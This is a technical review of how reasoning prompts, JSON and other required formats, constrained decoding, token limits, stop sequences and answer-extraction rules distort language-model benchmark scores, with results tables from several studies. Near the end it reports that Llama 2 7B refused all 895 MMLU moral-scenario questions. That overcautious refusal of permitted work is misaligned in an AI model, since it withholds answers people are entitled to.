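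Forbidding reasoning may stop a model from reasoning when it would have done so unasked. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave models the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, 25 times each, with three prompts. One said "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." Another said "Think step by step." The default prompt added no instruction, and many models without a thinking phase reasoned briefly anyway. Compared with direct answers, thinking step by step raised average accuracy by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini's gain of 4.4% was not statistically significant.

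The extra instruction made little difference for models with a thinking phase: o3-mini gained 2.9%, o4-mini gained 3.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%. One would expect this if the thinking phase already supplied the reasoning. Reasoning made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly in all 25 trials fell by 17.2%, so written steps can introduce errors on questions a model would otherwise get right.

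Newer models still do much worse on hard mathematics when they must answer directly. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 to give only the final answer. On problems from HMMT, a competition run by Harvard and MIT students, Gemini scored 50% and the other three scored between 3% and 10%. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, however, no model scored below 79% in any condition. Sprague and colleagues had found that reasoning improved results on that benchmark by as much as 66.9%, so recent models can evidently do much more of this arithmetic without writing it out.

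Su and colleagues also let models reason but limited the length of their output. With half its usual number of tokens, DeepSeek scored 17%, compared with 53% when it gave only an answer. They suggest that unfinished reasoning misleads the model, but a simpler explanation is that many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found this with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. The model's thinking used up all 256 tokens it was allowed, and it scored 8.4%.

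### JSON and the order of the fields

A format like JSON or XML only wraps the answer, at least in principle. A JSON reply to the overtime question might be:

```
{"reasoning": "40 x 10 = 400. 5 x 12 = 60.", "answer": 460}
```

A program can read the "answer" field without searching the text, but the order of the fields matters. If "answer" comes first, the model has to give a number before it reasons, and any reasoning it adds afterward can't change that number.

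In one of the best-known demonstrations that JSON hurts models, Tam and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of several names. They compared a plain instruction to use JSON with JSON mode, a setting that forces the reply to be valid JSON. Models did much worse in JSON mode, and the researchers found that every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning. The loss came from answering without reasoning first, and a different field order could have avoided it. On classification tasks, which need fewer steps, JSON mode was competitive with free text and sometimes better.

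Some of the other losses probably came from broken syntax. On GSM8K, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON of any kind and 23.4% when it specified the fields. About 60% of its JSON replies on that benchmark were unreadable, which could account for most of the difference. Broken syntax can't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop from 74.7% to 49.3%, because nearly all its replies were readable.

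Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, objected that the free-text and JSON-mode prompts were too different for a fair comparison. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt wrote this for .txt, which develops software for enforcing formats and so has an interest in the answer. Kurt reran three of the tasks on Llama-3-8B with better prompts, and enforcing the format raised accuracy slightly on all three, for instance from 73% to 77% on the last-letter task. Both last-letter scores came from a JSON prompt, so the rerun supports enforcing JSON once a prompt has asked for it, but it is weaker evidence that asking for JSON does not lower accuracy.

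### The format tax

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effects of asking for a format and enforcing it. They define the format tax as

$$\text{format tax}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{free-form}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{format required}}$$

so a positive tax means that the format hurts. They tested ten models, six of them open-weight, with four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Each format had one place for reasoning and another for the answer. The questions came from MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. A correct answer counted even if its structure was broken, so bad formatting alone did not lower a score.

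The usual way to enforce a format is grammar-constrained decoding. At every step, a program works out which tokens could continue a valid reply, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest:

$$p_{\text{constrained}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\cdot\mathbf{1}[x_t\text{ is allowed}]}{Z_t}$$

Here *Zₜ* is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose a reply must open with a brace, and the model gives the brace a probability of 0.3 and "The" 0.7. The program removes "The", which raises the brace's probability to 1.

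Enforcing a format as the model writes can change an answer as well as its form. Suppose the answer field accepts only whole numbers and the model's most probable answer is "7/2". The program allows the 7 but blocks the slash, so the reply may end up as 7. Researchers had long suspected that this kind of distortion caused most of the harm. To test this, Lee and colleagues ran the same prompts with and without enforcement. Any loss that appears without enforcement must come from the prompt.

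The table shows average changes from the free-form score, in percentage points, with thinking off.

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
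| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open-weight models and the older GPT-5 nano lost accuracy when the prompt merely asked for a format, but the three newer commercial models did not. GPT-5.4 nano gained about 10 points on the logic puzzles and lost about 1.5 points each in science and mathematics, so its average is a little misleading. Lee and colleagues suggest that the structured reply helped the model work through the puzzles more carefully.

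GPT-5.4 nano did very badly when the program enforced formats other than JSON. Its mathematics score fell by 59 points with XML, where it often wrote placeholders about how to solve the problem instead of an answer. GPT-5 nano handled the same prompt well, so the likely cause is that GPT-5.4 nano's training for structured replies concentrated on JSON.

Lee and colleagues tested the open-weight models in 72 combinations of model, task and format. For each combination, they compared the number of answers that changed from right to wrong with the number that changed from wrong to right. They found a statistically significant effect in 39 combinations. In 36 of these, the effect was already present with the prompt alone, and in the other 3 it appeared only when the format was enforced.

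Those counts understate the effect of enforcement, because a small effect often fails to reach significance on a few hundred questions. On average, the prompt lowered scores by 3.9 points and enforcement lowered them by another 1.6, so enforcement accounted for nearly 30% of the combined loss. Its share was larger for JSON in mathematics, where it lowered the scores of four of the six open-weight models by a further 3.5 to 10.9 points.

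### A loss created by the scoring program

Grading errors caused part of the drop in math accuracy that Lee and colleagues first measured under required formats. Their original grading program used text patterns to find each answer, then tried to convert it to a standard form. It worked well on free-form replies but missed many correct answers inside format markup. For example, it rejected "10%" when the stored answer was 10, and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" when the stored answer was "3,5,7".

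They replaced the program with a language model that judged whether two answers were mathematically equivalent. The average loss on MATH-500 fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the loss had come from the program's scoring errors. According to the judge, the program had wrongly failed 3.3% of free-form replies but 10.5% of Markdown replies. Because the errors were concentrated in the structured replies, instead of lowering every format's score by about the same amount, they looked just like a loss of mathematical ability.

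The remaining loss seems real, since a loss also appeared on the logic puzzles, where the answers are single letters that a program can find reliably. The evidence from GPQA is weaker, because only 7 of its 48 comparisons were significant.

### Why would asking for JSON hurt?

In about 110,000 pairs of replies to the same question, 71% of the structured replies were shorter than the free-form ones, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Answers changed from right to wrong least often when both replies were about equally long, and more than 40% of the time when the lengths differed most in either direction. Some of those changes must be random, because the models sampled each reply only once at a temperature of 1, but randomness alone wouldn't explain why the changes depended on length. A request for JSON may therefore get the model to write less reasoning, as an index-only rule does, but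 to a lesser degree.

If a required format makes a model worse at the task, the model should do better when it reasons before it starts on the format. Lee and colleagues tested this with a two-pass method. The model first answers with no mention of a format, and is then given its answer and asked to rewrite it as JSON. This significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Turning on the thinking phase improved 43 and worsened 11. Most of the loss remained when the prompt included worked examples or a description of the format.

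The two-pass method needs about twice as many tokens, and it may do more than change the format. Qwen3-8B scored 7 points higher on GPQA with two passes than with a free-form reply. Reformatting alone could not have added correct answers, so the second pass probably corrected some wrong answers or supplied missing ones.

### Is enforcement harmless?

Verma's results on GSM8K put the blame on enforcement instead. The table shows accuracy on 200 questions, averaged over five runs with thinking off.

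| Model | Free-form | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for JSON helped two of the models, but enforcing it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 25 points. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B had scored only 27.2% on free-form answers, compared with its usual 92% or so, because Verma had left thinking on and the token limit cut off the replies. Cutting off replies can easily turn a comparison of formats into a comparison of how many replies finish.

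The two studies report opposite results for Qwen3-8B, which lost 6.6 points from the format request alone in one and gained 4.2 in the other. This may be because GSM8K is much easier than the benchmarks in *The Format Tax*. The studies also differ on how much enforcing the format can lower scores, and the choice of model seems to be the main reason.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that enforcement can't lower expected accuracy under certain conditions. The prompt and the reasoning must stay the same, and the grammar must allow the correct answer, written *Y\**. If *R* is the fixed reasoning, then

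$$P_{\text{constrained}}(Y^*\mid x,R)=\frac{P(Y^*\mid x,R)}{\prod_t Z_t}\;\ge\;P(Y^*\mid x,R)$$

because no *Zₜ* can exceed 1. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of writing the right answer in the right form, and a 20% chance of breaking the syntax at one particular token. Removing that token raises the chance of success to 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

The proof also assumes that a right answer in the wrong form counts as wrong. Lee and colleagues accepted such answers, so enforcement could not raise scores in their tests by correcting the form. When a model writes its reasoning inside the JSON, enforcement can also change that reasoning, which the proof assumes does not happen. Llama-3.1-8B's loss is therefore compatible with the theorem.

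Nguyen and colleagues found that enforcement matched or improved the accuracy of open-weight models when the prompt and expected format stayed the same. They agree with *The Format Tax* that differences between formats come mainly from the prompt. But their largest and most consistent gains came from rules about the answer itself, such as that it must have exactly four letters. Such a rule gives the model information about the answer, so the score is not comparable with one from a test without the rule.

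A grammar also determines where a reply ends. Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, points out that the enforcement figure in *The Format Tax* therefore combines the effect of ending the reply with the effect of restricting its content, and separates the two on a different task. Small Qwen3 models had to choose one of ten software tools, or "None" if no tool was suitable. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping the reply after one line lowered the score on questions whose answer was "None" by 20.0 points, and restricting the reply to the permitted names raised it by 19.5, for a net change of −0.5. In the worst case, the two together lowered the score by 29.5 points. This grammar determined which answers were possible as well as how they were written, a use that *The Format Tax* explicitly excludes. A grammar that allows only the letters A to D is closer to this case than to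 a JSON wrapper.

### Capacity, long schemas and token limits

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that a required format hurts performance only when a model has little capacity to spare. In this account, keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and field names uses some of the capacity that would otherwise go into the problem, which does harm only when the model is already struggling. Fan tested four commercial models on 100 of the hardest problems from MATH. The schemas, which specify the fields of a JSON reply, ranged from a single answer field to a long nested structure with separate fields for the known values, the approach and each step.

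| Model | Free-form reasoning | JSON, answer only | JSON, one reasoning field | JSON, long schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 36.3% |

With one reasoning field, no model lost as much as a point. Without that field, GPT-4o fell to 17%, again because it had to answer directly. The long schema lowered the scores of three of the four models. When Fan asked for the same details in ordinary prose, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 80.7%, compared with 52.5% in JSON. The length of the instructions therefore explains only a small part of the loss.

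The token limit explains much more of the loss. Claude Haiku 4.5 could write at most 2,048 tokens, and 49% of its long-schema replies reached that limit. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, the model's score rose to 84.0%, only 4.7 points below its free-form score. This result also resolves an apparent conflict with *The Format Tax*, which found no loss for the same model with a simple schema and a limit of 8,192 tokens.

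GPT-4o mini is better evidence for the capacity explanation. It lost 28 points in Fan's main comparison although none of its replies reached the limit, and a higher limit barely helped. Across all four models and four hard benchmarks, the loss also tended to be larger for models that did worse on the other benchmarks. But accuracy doesn't fully explain the loss, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the same free-form accuracy in the main comparison and only Haiku suffered. Fan points out that Sonnet needed far fewer tokens to solve the same problems (a median of 94, against 665). That difference helps explain why Haiku reached the limit, but it is less direct support for the idea that formatting competes with reasoning for capacity.

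It is uncertain whether Claude Sonnet is unaffected by the required format. When Fan later repeated the long-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, but the same results would appear if the long schema made Sonnet much worse at the task.

Fan also tested the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its score fell from 96.2% in free form to 91.0% in JSON. The model answered ten problems correctly only in free form and three only in JSON, a difference that could be due to chance. With thinking on, the loss shrank to 2.3 points.

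### Which tests should still worry about this?

Requiring a model to reply with only an index lowers accuracy slightly on questions of pure recall, such as the one about the kidney, but a lot on problems with several steps if the model can't reason first. In Lim and Lim's results from the previous section, nearly all the replies to the numeral prompt on MMLU-Pro were valid, but the benchmark includes many calculations, so even those scores probably understate what the models could do if they could reason before answering.

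The best evidence that JSON and similar wrappers make models worse at a task comes from open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and from small or older commercial models, on hard mathematics and logic with thinking turned off. Long schemas and tight token limits increase the loss. A recent commercial model with a simple schema and enough tokens probably loses little or nothing, though *The Format Tax* tested only four commercial models and no open-weight model above 32 billion parameters.

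Thinking does not prevent a format from lowering quality on every kind of task. Lee and colleagues had models write texts in LaTeX and had another model judge the quality of the texts. With thinking on, the format lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 8.4 points and GPT-5 nano's by 7.9, slightly more than with thinking off. Scores were similar when the researchers removed the markup before judging, so the writing itself had become worse. Writing the text first and converting it to LaTeX in a second pass reduced the losses to 2.6 and 1.1 points.

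## How does turning the reply into a score change the result?

A few settings determine where a model's reply ends, which part of it counts as the answer, and whether it counts at all. Most readers of a score never see these settings. The audit by Berriche and colleagues, introduced earlier for its five-stage formula, has the most detailed evidence on them.

The audit covers eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. The ten models are the proprietary GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general open-weight models, and four smaller or older open models specialized for cybersecurity. For each benchmark, Berriche and colleagues tried to rebuild the test from its documentation and released code, and checked nine settings, such as the prompt, the token limit and the extraction rule. The documentation didn't specify 36 of the 72 settings, and the released code or examples conflicted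 with the documentation or with each other on 8 more.

They then changed one setting at a time where they could. To compare extraction rules, they applied both rules to the same stored replies, so any difference must come from the scoring. To compare prompts or token limits, they had to generate new replies. They also ran every model again through one standardized pipeline, with no stop sequence and, for most tasks, a high token limit. GPT-5.4 read each reply and compared it with the stored answer, and an unreadable reply counted as wrong.

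### Replies that end too early

A stop sequence is a string that ends the reply as soon as the model writes it. RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions, used a line break as its stop sequence. This works for a model that writes "B" and then starts a new line, because only the text after the letter is cut off. But Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, and its reasoning contains a line break near the start, so the scoring program received only empty replies and gave the model 0.0%. After Berriche and colleagues fixed the problem, the model scored 85.9%.

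The fix removed the line break as a stop sequence, raised the token limit from 100 to 2,048, and deleted the reasoning before the program looked for an answer. Together, these changes raised Qwen3.6's score by 85.9 points. Removing the line break alone might have raised it less, because 100 tokens may not have been enough for the reasoning.

SecEval, another of the benchmarks, limited each reply to five tokens, enough for a few letters. The Microsoft service that ran GPT-5.4 for the audit rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The test program stored each error message as the model's reply and searched it for the letters A to D. Some of the letters it found matched the correct answers, so it reported a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

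GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.4% on the same benchmark, against 72.6% in the standardized run. GPT-OSS is a reasoning model, so five tokens were probably too few for it to reach an answer, though the audit did not test this separately.

Both settings make sense for a base model, which may otherwise follow its answer with another question, but they are a bad fit for models that write out their reasoning before answering. Scores of 0.0% and 0.3% are easy to recognize as errors. A limit that cuts off one reply in ten would distort the score less but could easily go unnoticed.

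### Finding the answer

RedSage-Bench's program computes three scores from the same replies: exact match, prefix match (which accepts any reply that begins with the right letter), and a pattern search for a letter in the text. Its makers do not say which score is official.

| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Pattern search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primus-Merged 8B | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 8B | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
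| Llama-3.3 70B | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 2.1% | 45.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |

Primus-Merged often wrote the correct letter and then continued in prose, which exact match does not allow. Across all ten models, the median difference between exact and prefix match was only 1.3 points. The choice of rule hardly matters for most of the models, but it makes a very large difference for a few, including RedSage-Qwen3, whose developers also made the benchmark.

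A lenient rule can also misread replies. With four options, 25.5% is about what guessing would produce, yet GPT-OSS averaged 84.7% on these questions in the standardized run. The pattern search was probably picking up letters that weren't the model's answers. Something similar happened on SECURE, where Primus-Merged often copied out the list of options before discussing them. The extraction program took the first option letter it found, so it recorded the "A" at the top of the copied list. Berriche and colleagues wrote this program themselves because SECURE's makers had released none, so the error is less a sign of a problem with SECURE than an example of how easily a reasonable-looking rule can fail.

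Scoring rules can also differ in where they look for the answer. CTI-Bench tells the model to put a code describing the severity of a software vulnerability on the last line of its reply. Its scoring program accepts the last such code anywhere in the reply, while a similar task in AthenaBench accepts a code only on the last line. Berriche and colleagues applied both rules to the same replies. The rules gave different results for 30.4% of the replies in which at least one rule found a code. For Primus-Merged, the figure was 96.5%, because the model tended to write the code and then continue with unrelated text.

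An extraction rule can't recover an answer that isn't in the reply. CyberMetric's prompt ended with the instruction "Always return in this format: 'ANSWER: X'", where X was meant to stand for a letter. Gemma-4 copied the X on 404 of 500 questions. Foundation-Sec returned an empty reply on 490 and Primus-Nemotron on 401, while Primus-Merged continued the instruction on 343 instead of answering. Foundation-Sec scored 1.0% and Gemma-4 scored 4.0%, against a median of 91.9% for the unaffected models. In the standardized run, which reworded the instruction, Foundation-Sec scored 85.2% and Gemma-4 scored 95.2%. A solved example in the prompt would probably have made clear what X meant.

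How the program picks tokens can make such a failure more or less likely. CyberMetric's paper describes random sampling, but its released code sets no sampling options, so in practice it always took the most probable token. Primus-Merged scored 17.2% this way and 57.2% with sampling. The switch changed whether the model was right on 274 of the 500 questions, which implies that 237 answers went from wrong to right and 37 from right to wrong. Sampling made the model more likely to write "ANSWER: A" than to continue the instruction. Most other models' scores changed by three points or less with sampling.

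The loss also varies by model and benchmark, so one can't correct for it by adding back a constant. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists how often text patterns failed to find an answer in each case. For Llama-3 8B, they failed on 0.1% of replies to the science questions of ARC-Challenge, 16.1% on MMLU-Pro and 25.2% on GPQA. On ARC-Challenge, they failed on 97.6% of replies from the smallest EuroLLM model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and on none from the 9-billion-parameter version. A comparison of two models, or of an easy and a hard test, can therefore include a large difference in how often the patterns find an answer.

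### Which replies count?

In one CTI-Bench task, a model reads 1,000 descriptions of software vulnerabilities and matches each to a code for the type of weakness. The benchmark excludes unreadable replies from the score. Gemma-4 gave only two readable replies, both correct, so it scored 100.0%. Counting the other 998 replies as wrong lowers the score to 0.2%. In the standardized run, the model scored 70.9%.

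The first two scores come from the same replies, but the third required new ones. Of the 998 unreadable replies, 945 contained text but no weakness code, including one that repeated the number 262594. The remaining 53 must have been empty. The original code was written for hosted chat services and did not define the chat template that a locally run model expects. The standardized run used Gemma-4's own template. This difference may explain the improvement, but Berriche and colleagues did not test it separately.

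A perfect score on two replies is very weak evidence, because a model that is right 70.9% of the time has about a 50% chance of getting both right (0.709² ≈ 0.50).

Berriche and colleagues count unreadable replies as wrong in their standardized pipeline and say that leaving them out inflates scores. Their own data support leaving them out more than this suggests. They list 19 combinations of model and task in which the two policies give scores more than five points apart on the same replies. In all 19, leaving out the unreadable replies gave a score closer to the one from the standardized run. The table below shows five of these combinations.

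| Model and task | Unreadable replies left out | Counted as wrong | Standardized run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, weakness type | 100.0% | 0.2% | 70.9% |
| Primus-Nemotron, weakness type | 71.7% | 9.1% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.3, CTI-Bench multiple choice | 66.1% | 24.7% | 65.6% |
| Foundation-Sec, CTI-Bench multiple choice | 32.9% | 27.8% | 56.4% |
| Foundation-Sec, SECURE true-or-false | 77.8% | 1.5% | 81.1% |

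We would expect this if most of the failures had little to do with how hard the question was. That can't be assumed, because Lim and Lim report that Llama 3.1 70B followed the letter rule mostly on questions it could answer. Leaving replies out also rewards a model for not answering hard questions, which is a good reason not to leave them out when ranking models.

A third policy is to pick an option at random when a reply to a multiple-choice question contains no answer that can be found, as *ABCD* (2026) does. This can have a large effect on a comparison. Take the invented models P and Q from the first section, and suppose that each question had four options. Out of 1,000 replies, P had 665 correct and 50 unreadable, and Q had 595 correct and 300 unreadable. Random picks would add about 12.5 correct answers for P and 75 for Q, so P's lead would shrink from 7 points to less than 1. In *ABCD*,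 the policy matters little for most models, because about 98% of their replies had the intended format. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) left out its unreadable replies, and its policy also matters little, because there were only 71 among 102,048.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts unreadable replies as wrong because extraction failures partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in the language of the test. Given the same instruction to put the answer in `\boxed{}`, Gemma-3-4B gave no extractable answer in 97.99% of its Korean replies and 13.33% of its English ones. The researchers still wrote better extraction rules for Korean and rescored the replies, which was sensible because a score near zero would not have measured what the model knew.

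### What happened to the rankings

When Berriche and colleagues standardized the pipeline, all ten models except GPT-5.4 moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the original and standardized rankings, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Benchmark | Original scores, lowest to highest | Standardized scores, lowest to highest | Rank correlation |
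|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | 36.0–87.0% | 74.0–90.0% | −0.47 |
| SecEval | 0.3–78.0% | 57.0–82.0% | 0.03 |
| AthenaBench | 21.0–76.8% | 50.6–75.3% | 0.42 |
| SecBench | 33.9–85.2% | 66.3–89.7% | 0.50 |
| CTI-Bench | 27.3–55.8% | 37.5–55.4% | 0.64 |
| SECURE | 25.8–92.4% | 79.7–92.5% | 0.65 |
| RedSage-Bench | 25.5–90.9% | 75.1–91.1% | 0.71 |
| CyberMetric | 1.0–96.8% | 85.2–96.2% | 0.73 |

The best scores hardly changed, but the worst rose sharply. On CyberMetric, the gap between the best and worst models fell from 96 points to 11, so most of the original gap came from how well the models handled the test's settings. The RedSage-Bench figures already exclude the line-break problem, which would have lowered Qwen3.6's score to 0.0%.

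Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on all eight benchmarks. On MMLU-CS, the computer-security part of MMLU, all four specialized models fell three to seven places. Someone who chose a specialized model for its original rank there might have been better off with a general one.

When scores are this close together, small differences can also move a model several places. MMLU-CS has only 100 questions, so its scores have a margin of error of up to about 7.5 points. Berriche and colleagues tested whether the moves were due to chance in which questions were included by repeatedly resampling the questions. Every move of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples, so such chance doesn't explain the large moves. The exact order of neighboring models is often uncertain, though.

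A better extraction program alone would not have prevented these ranking changes. Berriche and colleagues scored both the original and the standardized replies with one text pattern, and compared that pattern with the GPT-5.4 judge on the standardized replies. On five of the eight benchmarks, standardizing the replies changed the ranking more than switching to the judge did. On AthenaBench, the rank correlation was 0.34 between the original and standardized replies and 0.99 between the pattern and the judge.

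The audit has several weaknesses. Some of its "original" scores partly reflect the auditors' own choices, because SecBench's makers released no prompt, extraction program or generation settings. Berriche and colleagues supplied a 16-token limit and a letter search, and part of the later improvement on SecBench may come only from undoing those choices. The CyberMetric figures for the placeholder compare affected models with unaffected ones, so they don't isolate the placeholder's effect. The main comparison uses one stored run per model, so it can't show how much scores vary between runs.

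GPT-5.4 was both a judge and one of the models under test, but two checks largely supported its verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the other nine models' replies and agreed with 99.6% of the verdicts. Two people checked 120 especially difficult cases and found that GPT-5.4 had judged 113 correctly.

Berriche and colleagues studied only cybersecurity, partly because its structured answers make failures easy to see. Failures this large may be rarer in other fields, but stop sequences, token limits and line breaks work the same way in all of them.

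### Training gains that are partly format gains

Format failures matter even more when researchers compare a model before and after further training. Suppose that *v* is the valid-reply rate and *a* the accuracy among valid replies, with subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after. The gain in the score is then

$$v_1a_1-v_0a_0=(v_1-v_0)\,a_0+v_1\,(a_1-a_0)$$

If training raises the share of readable replies (*v*) from 50% to 95% and the accuracy of those replies (*a*) from 70% to 72%, the score rises from 35.0% to 68.4%. Of those 33.4 points, 31.5 come from the extra readable replies and 1.9 from better answers.

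*Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers* (Strozzi, 2026) reports an extreme case. Strozzi trained small Qwen3.5 models on 353 worked solutions and tested them on 200 reasoning tasks, such as recognizing a logical fallacy. A program scored 167 of the tasks by looking for a line beginning "ANSWER:", and Claude Opus 4.7 judged the other 33. Before this training, Qwen3.5-4B passed none of the 200 tasks. Spot checks showed that it often reached the right answer but did not reliably write the required line. When Claude Opus judged every task, the model passed 85.0%.

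Strozzi also ran the tests with a written procedure for each task in the prompt. The scores with the procedure were:

| Model | Mostly scored by the answer line | Scored entirely by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B before training | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after training | 88.0% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B after training | 82.5% | 91.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 98.5% |

Training improved the 4B model's score by 88 points when replies were scored by their answer line, and by 14.5 points when another model judged them. Without the procedure in the prompt, the gains were 83.5 and 7.0 points. Scoring by the answer line also put the trained 2B model ahead of the much stronger Claude Haiku 4.5, which had never been trained on the required format.

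The missing line can't fully explain the score of zero, because the 33 open-ended tasks never depended on it. In the later run without the procedure, the model passed 170 tasks, including at least three open-ended ones, since there were only 167 others. The two runs used separate replies, so something else may have gone wrong in the first one. The 4B model also seems to have been a base model, which makes it less surprising that it ignored a format rule. Strozzi ran each test only once.

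In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) studied models that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics. These models often score higher than their base models on general tests too, which researchers have taken as a sign that the training carries over to other subjects. On one science question, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." and the trained model ended with "B" inside `\boxed{}`. An extraction program that looks only for the box marks the first reply wrong and the second right, although both chose B.

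Lyu scored the same replies with extraction programs from public code and with a new program that also accepts an answer stated in the text. For four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, tested on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with the new one. About 82% of the apparent gain therefore came from a change in where the models wrote their answers. That share was 77% when language models read a sample of the replies instead. It was still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer, because the trained models followed that instruction more often.

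The 82% figure pools only comparisons with a clear gain, and it falls to 75% when Lyu includes every comparison with any change. Lyu also devised the prompts and some of the pairings of program and benchmark, so the figures do not measure how far any published result is inflated. In one pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained by a different method, almost none of the gain came from format, because the base model already used the box when asked.

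Reinforcement learning can improve answers as well as their format. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy under a lenient rule from 30.0% to 40.8%. The strict score also ended at 40.8%, since by then 98.3% of replies had the required tag. The change in the lenient score, not the strict one, shows how much the answers improved.

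### Does log-probability scoring avoid the problem?

Log-probability scoring takes the most probable option letter as the answer, so it skips all of these steps, including cutting off the reply and searching it.

Scoring the full text of each option also produces an answer to every question. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) calls this cloze scoring and notes that the model never sees the other options, so their order can't affect the result. But in *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a test of healthcare knowledge, scores fell notably when the researchers compared the probabilities of the options instead of having the model write an answer. They attributed this partly to the model being unable to weigh the options against each other.

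In the letter version, the most probable letter may differ from the choice the model would make in its written reply. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this on six instruction-tuned models in *My Answer is C*. The MMLU prompt included the instruction to "only give a single letter". They recorded the most probable option letter at the start of the reply, then let the model write and used a trained classifier to identify its choice. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) added Gemma 7B. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the two methods gave different choices.

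| Model | Mismatch rate | MMLU accuracy, written answer | MMLU accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 50.8% | 30.2% |

When a model begins its reply with "Sure! The answer is", the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the first token are not the probabilities of its final choice. *Look at the Text* found that Gemma 7B usually began with "Answer:" and the Llama 2 models with a space. Taking the probabilities at a later token instead made the choices slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers.

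The accuracies differ less than the mismatch rates suggest. For Llama 2 7B, the two methods disagreed on more than half of the questions, but the scores differed by only six points because many of the disagreements were between two wrong answers or canceled each other out. Comparing only the averages would miss most of the disagreement.

Log-probability scoring also hides refusals. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 MMLU questions about moral scenarios. Scoring the written replies counts these refusals as failures, while the first-token method still assigns an answer to each question.

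Incidental details of the prompt can also skew this method's results. Wang and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B a set of opinion questions, using a dummy question whose answer was "C" to show the format. The model's most probable first letter was then "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only asked it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread much more evenly.

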